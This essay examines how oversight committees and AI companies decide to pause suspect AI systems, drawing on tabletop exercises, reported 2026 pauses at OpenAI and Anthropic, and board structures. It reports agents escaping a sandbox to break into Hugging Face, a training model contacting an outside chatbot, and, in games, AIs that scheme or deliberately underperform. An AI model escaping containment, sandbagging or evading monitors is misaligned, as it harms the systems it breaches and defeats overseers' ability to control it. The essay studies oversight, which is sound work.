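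The first turn is more relevant to a suspect AI system because the players had to act before they knew the cause. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war requiring a show of force near Taiwan, whereas a rogue AI agent would require rapid cooperation with China. They could not do both, so some looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating datacentres that the attacker might have compromised. Similarly, the blockade in 1962 was a reasonable choice under several theories of what Khrushchev wanted.

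The exercise doesn't show whether officials would stop a system on suspicion. The agents had already escaped when the players first met, and the second briefing told them the cause, which the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* doesn't learn in time. Smith and colleagues also report no votes. Their notetakers listed the questions, capabilities and plans that players thought important, so the results don't show whether discussion changed a group's views or the others followed one former deputy secretary.

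RAND has run exercises in this format 52 times across nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". He counts more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players in each two-hour run. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members. These officials are better stand-ins for a real committee than the analysts who filled two thirds of the seats in Robot Insurgency, though they too had only one session.

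### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project's games come closer to the Oversight Committee's problem. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario *AI 2027*, and the project has since run games that start from it. Steven Adler describes one with a dozen players in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. One played the American president, another his chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and a roll of the dice at the start decided what the AI valued. His AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

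Whether the players paused seems to depend heavily on how the organisers set up the main characters. According to a player who took part in two of the games, one had an American president who was much more worried and capable than the organisers really expect. He led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was worried but had little to offer an American government and a leading company that did not share its fears. It could not even persuade Brazil to back its proposal, and the AIs won easily. In that game the companies' safety tests missed the misaligned AI because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided anyway.

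Another game produced a false alarm. The leading Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it told them that it was deliberately underperforming, and they concluded with horror that it was misaligned. Its player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to smooth the transition to advanced AI. The game is a useful addition to *AI 2027*, which has no branch in which the suspect system turns out to be aligned. A committee that treated every sign of underperformance as proof of hostility would have shut down a system that was trying to help it.

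These are anecdotes from a handful of players, so they don't show how often players choose to stop. *AI 2027* drew on earlier games, and later games take their pace from *AI 2027*, so a result that appears in both the games and the scenario may come from shared assumptions. Having a person play the AI is another weakness. Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligent system's would be, which makes the humans' task too easy. But someone told to play a misaligned AI has every reason to scheme, and a real system might not scheme.

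### Forty-three races without a delay

Intelligence Rising is an older exercise and comes closest to providing a count. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people formed four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, which covered two years, the teams chose policies and divided up their research effort without knowing the others' choices. The race ended with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deployed such a system, a dice roll determined whether it was safe.

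In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice of waiting, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Ignorance of the danger doesn't explain this, since at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players in company roles spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, then cut corners near the end. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat.

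If 40 independent groups had turned down the offer, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate of delay among such groups would be about 7 per cent. But all the groups played by the same rules, which favoured deployment. Each team had conditions for winning, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. A team that waited then had no later turn in which to deploy, so it gave up its chance of winning, whereas a real company can wait a month and still release its model.

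In the game, one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If three teams each deploy a system with a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the game ends well only 34 per cent of the time. If one team waits, the chance rises to 49 per cent. Every team benefits, but only the team that waited bears the disadvantage of waiting. Executives on an oversight committee face much the same incentives when they argue that a rival will carry on regardless.

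Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their influence on the results. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they deliberately built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The result on delays probably holds despite the missing forms, because facilitators would be likely to remember a team that held back. Their observation that players portrayed companies as less responsible than either government is harder to interpret. It may predict how executives will behave, or only show how people interested in AI safety imagine them.

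### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

The first pause followed an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the platform's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI presented the move as a way to ensure the technology's safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The company's own post, *Path to Astra*, specifies that it paused for two weeks one kind of training, reinforcement learning aimed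 at deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The announcement came 29 days after OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents, though the pause may have begun earlier. OpenAI was acting on a completed break-in that the victim had already made public, which was much stronger evidence than the ambiguous probe readings against Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

The September incident moved much faster. On 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfigured domain name system, which translates web addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's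 *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (in Chinese). Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (in Russian).

OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a system quickly. Under its Control Room system, the software that runs a model must get permission before producing each piece of output. After a stop order, the output ends within 35 seconds. If the Control Room fails, every request is blocked until it recovers, so the default in an emergency is to stop, which is a better default than the Oversight Committee had. But in 35 seconds, a system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do as much thinking as a person does in almost half an hour.

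OpenAI also replayed the July attack with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but detecting a known attack in a replay is easier than detecting a new one. The monitors are themselves largely AI models, so they could have the same blind spots as the systems they watch.

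Stopping a run that has just broken its limits takes little deliberation. Deciding when to restart is closer to what a crisis committee does, because by then the alarm has passed and the losses from waiting keep growing. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and it judged for itself when it had them. IT之家 and The Insider attribute the September pause to the company, without saying who decided or whether anyone objected. No record like the ExComm tapes is available for either pause, and outsiders would need at least meeting minutes to know whether anyone argued for a longer one.

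OpenAI's 11-day pause probably weakened its competitive position only modestly. If a rival were two months behind, as DeepCent is in *AI 2027*, the pause would use up about 18 per cent of the lead. It may also have done less harm than usual because computing power was scarce, and less training leaves more of it for customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because heavy use of its Astra model was straining its capacity. OpenAI nevertheless maintains that the pause hurt it competitively, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

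Siddiqui describes pressure from outside and from staff, including viral warnings from former researchers and a series of resignations. Siddiqui also reports that before the incident of 20 September, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, so he was already open to slowing down when the incident gave him a concrete reason to.

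The clearest dissent on record concerns how OpenAI treats monitoring rather than the pauses themselves. After OpenAI dismissed them, three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published a letter urging the board and the company's safety committees to suspend work on models that would be harder to monitor. In September, all three had publicly warned about safety or called for a slowdown. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle, according to reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. Colleagues cannot easily check the denial, so even if it is true, some may keep their own doubts to themselves.

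### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest real case to a vote on a suspect AI system. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported, and Reuters relayed, that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model had not broken into any outsider's systems, so the company was acting on a warning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave the model as an example of one the company was holding back until it had more time to meet its safety standards.

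Deciding not to release a model settles only part of the question the Oversight Committee faced. Agent-4 was not on sale either, and it was dangerous because OpenBrain used it internally to design its successor. OpenAI's November document treats internal use as a separate stage, in which employees give models access to code, company messages and infrastructure, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A company that delays a launch could therefore still be using the model internally.

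Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. On 31 August, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the pre-training of new advanced models, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said that it decided this independently of any security incidents. If so, the company chose caution without an emergency, whereas no team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment even over an imminent safety concern. By the earlier yardstick, the delay also gives up the most lead time of these measures,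 since six weeks would use up 70 per cent of a two-month lead.

Anthropic's statement has the same gaps as OpenAI's. It shows that the company acted, but not who proposed the delay, how many people agreed or what they would have done if a rival had been closer.

The real pauses are consistent with the result from Intelligence Rising. The companies lost days or weeks and could then carry on, while the players would have given up the prize. Both results fit the rule that groups stop when stopping is temporary and they lose little by it. If the rule holds, companies will show much less restraint when they believe the next system will decide the race.

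### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), the company planned to score each model's risks from low to critical after applying safeguards. It would release only models scored medium or below and continue developing only those scored high or below. The board had a veto.

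Under the later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group consists of leaders from different parts of the company and recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's executives can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. That committee became an independent body led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter in 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*. Along with the full board, it can delay a release.

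| Body | Who sits on it | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders from several departments | Recommends |
| OpenAI's executives | Senior management | Approve or reject the recommendation |
| Safety and Security Committee | Members of the board, under an independent chair | Oversees, and with the full board can delay a release |
| Outside assessors, from November 2026 | Four research organisations | Investigate and publish, but have no vote |

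This is closer to Kennedy's arrangement than to the Oversight Committee's. A few people can overrule the advisory group, either to stop a model or to carry on with it. The advisers also may not see every case. In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, which leaves open whether either body considered the pauses before they happened.

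On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. OpenAI already has an arrangement similar to the board committee, so its experience is the best available guide to how much such a committee can do at the other companies.

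### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's own history shows that a board may be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal authority to make. On 17 November 2023, four of the company's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost the entire staff then threatened to resign, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire them. Five days later, MediaNama reported, Altman was back as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

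A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, so this was not a vote on a dangerous AI system. The case still shows that a formal majority may not be enough when a company's value lies in people who can leave. The directors controlled the vote, but those people sided with Altman. For the same reason, the officials in *AI 2027* drop their plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive.

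OpenAI gave its board the veto over models only a month later. A veto is easier to sustain than the dismissal of a popular chief executive, because it delays a product and leaves everyone's job intact. But staff who own shares also lose money when a release slips, and investors can press directors more quietly than they did in 2023. If AI systems come to do most of a company's research, employees will find it harder to overturn a board's decision by threatening to leave, but the board will depend more on the systems it is supposed to judge.

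### Size, independence and outsiders

Adding members helps a committee very little if its members all get their information from the same source. The approximation under which nine AI judges are equivalent to about two independent ones also applies to people.

| Members | Worth, if correlation is 0.2 | Worth, if correlation is 0.5 | Worth, if correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 votes | 1.7 votes | 1.2 votes |
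| 10 | 3.6 votes | 1.8 votes | 1.2 votes |
| 20 | 4.2 votes | 1.9 votes | 1.2 votes |

A committee of five whose judgements correlate at 0.2 provides more independent information than a committee of 20 whose judgements correlate at 0.5. Small groups also have the advantage that each member has more time to speak and fewer people share the blame. But they can miss facts that nobody present knows, so a committee of five works best if its members come from different places and can question staff directly.

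The same arithmetic applies to layers of review. Suppose that OpenAI's advisory group, its executives and its board committee would each catch a flawed safety case 60 per cent of the time. If they judged independently, all three would miss the flaw about 6 per cent of the time. If each read the same document and nothing else, they would all miss it 40 per cent of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

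People who are more independent of the company tend to know less about the model. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of insiders, who know the most and have the most to lose from a delay. Outside directors have less at stake but hear mainly what management chooses to tell them, roughly as Kennedy did with the CIA in 1961. The experiments on hidden profiles suggest that the knowledge gap is the more serious problem, because a committee can discuss a bad briefing openly and at length without learning what it omitted.

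Outside assessors could help to close the gap. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to judge, among other things, whether the company's models could covertly work against it and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential material out of its reports, but not to omit findings simply because they are unfavourable.

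One of the terms is a particular problem for hidden profiles. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. The most valuable fact in a hidden profile is often known to only one person, like the engineer's stuck valve, and such facts are the most likely to come up in conversation and the least likely to appear in a document. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would alert a careful reader. A board committee that heard from the assessors in private, without this restriction, would learn more than the public does.

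The assessors also have no vote. ExComm barely discussed Bohlen's advice, so access to a committee does not ensure that it considers what it is told. Requiring the committee to answer an outside objection in writing before it proceeds would take little effort. Nobody seems to have tested this experimentally, but it resembles the accountability that improved decisions in Kroon's prison exercise.

The most important choice in a voting rule is which side has to find a majority. OpenAI's requirement of a safety review before each new stage and the supermajority that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes both put the burden on those who want to proceed, but neither helps if the members all trust the same monitor.

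The experiments also suggest that members should speak before the person with the final say. At OpenAI, the executives who approve or reject a recommendation are colleagues of the people who write it, and presumably in some cases their superiors. Groups with less dominant leaders usually bring out more facts, so the advisory group would do well to record each member's estimate of the danger before any executive gives a view. The dismissal of the three researchers is a reminder that members also need protection. Sincere critics improve decisions more reliably than appointed ones, so a company cannot make up for members' silence by appointing critics.

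A committee could also commit itself to limits before a crisis. On 1 December InfoCom reported a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a limit, and the test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This is close to what the dismissed researchers had asked for. If a limit is fixed in advance, a committee does not have to choose one while a rival is catching up. But OpenAI wants to measure progress chiefly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures. The proposal also does not say who would enforce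 the limits.
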